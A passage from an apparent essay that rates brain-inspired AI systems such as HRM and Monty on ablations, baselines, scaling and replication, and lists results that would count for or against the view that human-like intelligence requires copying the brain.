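| Ablation | Minor parts only | Failed: the hierarchy added little | Partly passed: nobody tested the two speeds alone | Partly: simpler neurons did as well in a bigger network | Not shown |
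| Fair baseline | Weak: the rival lacked the usual training aids | Failed: better baselines came close or won | Fairly good, within the team's own tests | Weak: small networks only | Not shown |
| New kinds of task | Not shown: new rotations and noise only | Failed: it can't attempt a puzzle without retraining | Partly: several kinds of test, but it practised some formats | Not shown | Not shown |
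| Gains persist with scale | Not shown beyond 77 objects | Not shown | Not shown beyond about 1 billion weights | Not shown | Not shown |
| Independent replication | Partly: Goria got similar scores | The score partly, the explanation no | Not shown for the hierarchy | Not shown | Not shown |

HRM has the worst ratings partly because it has received the most scrutiny. Flourish's column is nearly empty because it has not published a system, so nobody can say whether its ideas are better or worse than HRM's.

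Monty is hard to ablate properly because it could not recognise objects without its object models. The useful test is to swap in a method that isn't based on the cortex, such as one of the specialised robotics programs, and give it the same few views and the same sensor.

### Results that would count against each side

Both sides can currently explain away most results. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, for example, recommends its research programme whether current AI plateaus in three years or in fifteen, so continued progress by LLMs won't count against it for a long time. It would be better if both sides said now what would change their minds.

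These results would count against the view that human-like general intelligence requires copying the brain:

- An ordinary transformer spends a year in one job, and its judgement improves as much as a new employee's would while it keeps its old skills. This would remove the best-supported difference between people and LLMs.
- A robot that runs on a conventional deep network cracks eggs, separates the yolks and makes omelettes in dozens of kitchens it has never seen. *NeuroAI and Beyond* gives this as something that no existing system can do.
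- An LLM trained only on text from before linear algebra existed learns the subject from textbooks and extends it. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't.
- Over many projects, replacing the brain-like feature with an arbitrary one of the same size usually makes no difference.

And these would count against the view that deep learning can get there without the brain's help:

- A feature that designers took from the brain and named in advance beats an equally well-tuned transformer, and its advantage in data holds steady or grows between 1 billion and 100 billion weights.
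- A brain-inspired system learns the meanings of words from the recordings of what children see and hear, on which standard networks scored near chance.
- AI systems stop improving at long, badly defined jobs for several years while companies keep spending more on computation.

The last of these, a stall, would be evidence against current deep learning, but it wouldn't show that imitating the brain is the solution. It would equally support Marcus, who favors symbolic programs.

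People would disagree about whether some results came from resembling the brain. If an LLM learned to keep improving by storing its experiences and training on them overnight, neuroscientists would credit the hippocampus, which replays experiences during sleep, and engineers would credit Long-Ji Lin, who introduced experience replay in reinforcement learning. An ablation could help here too. If replaying events in their original order worked better than picking them at random, that would be evidence that the resemblance to the hippocampus mattered.
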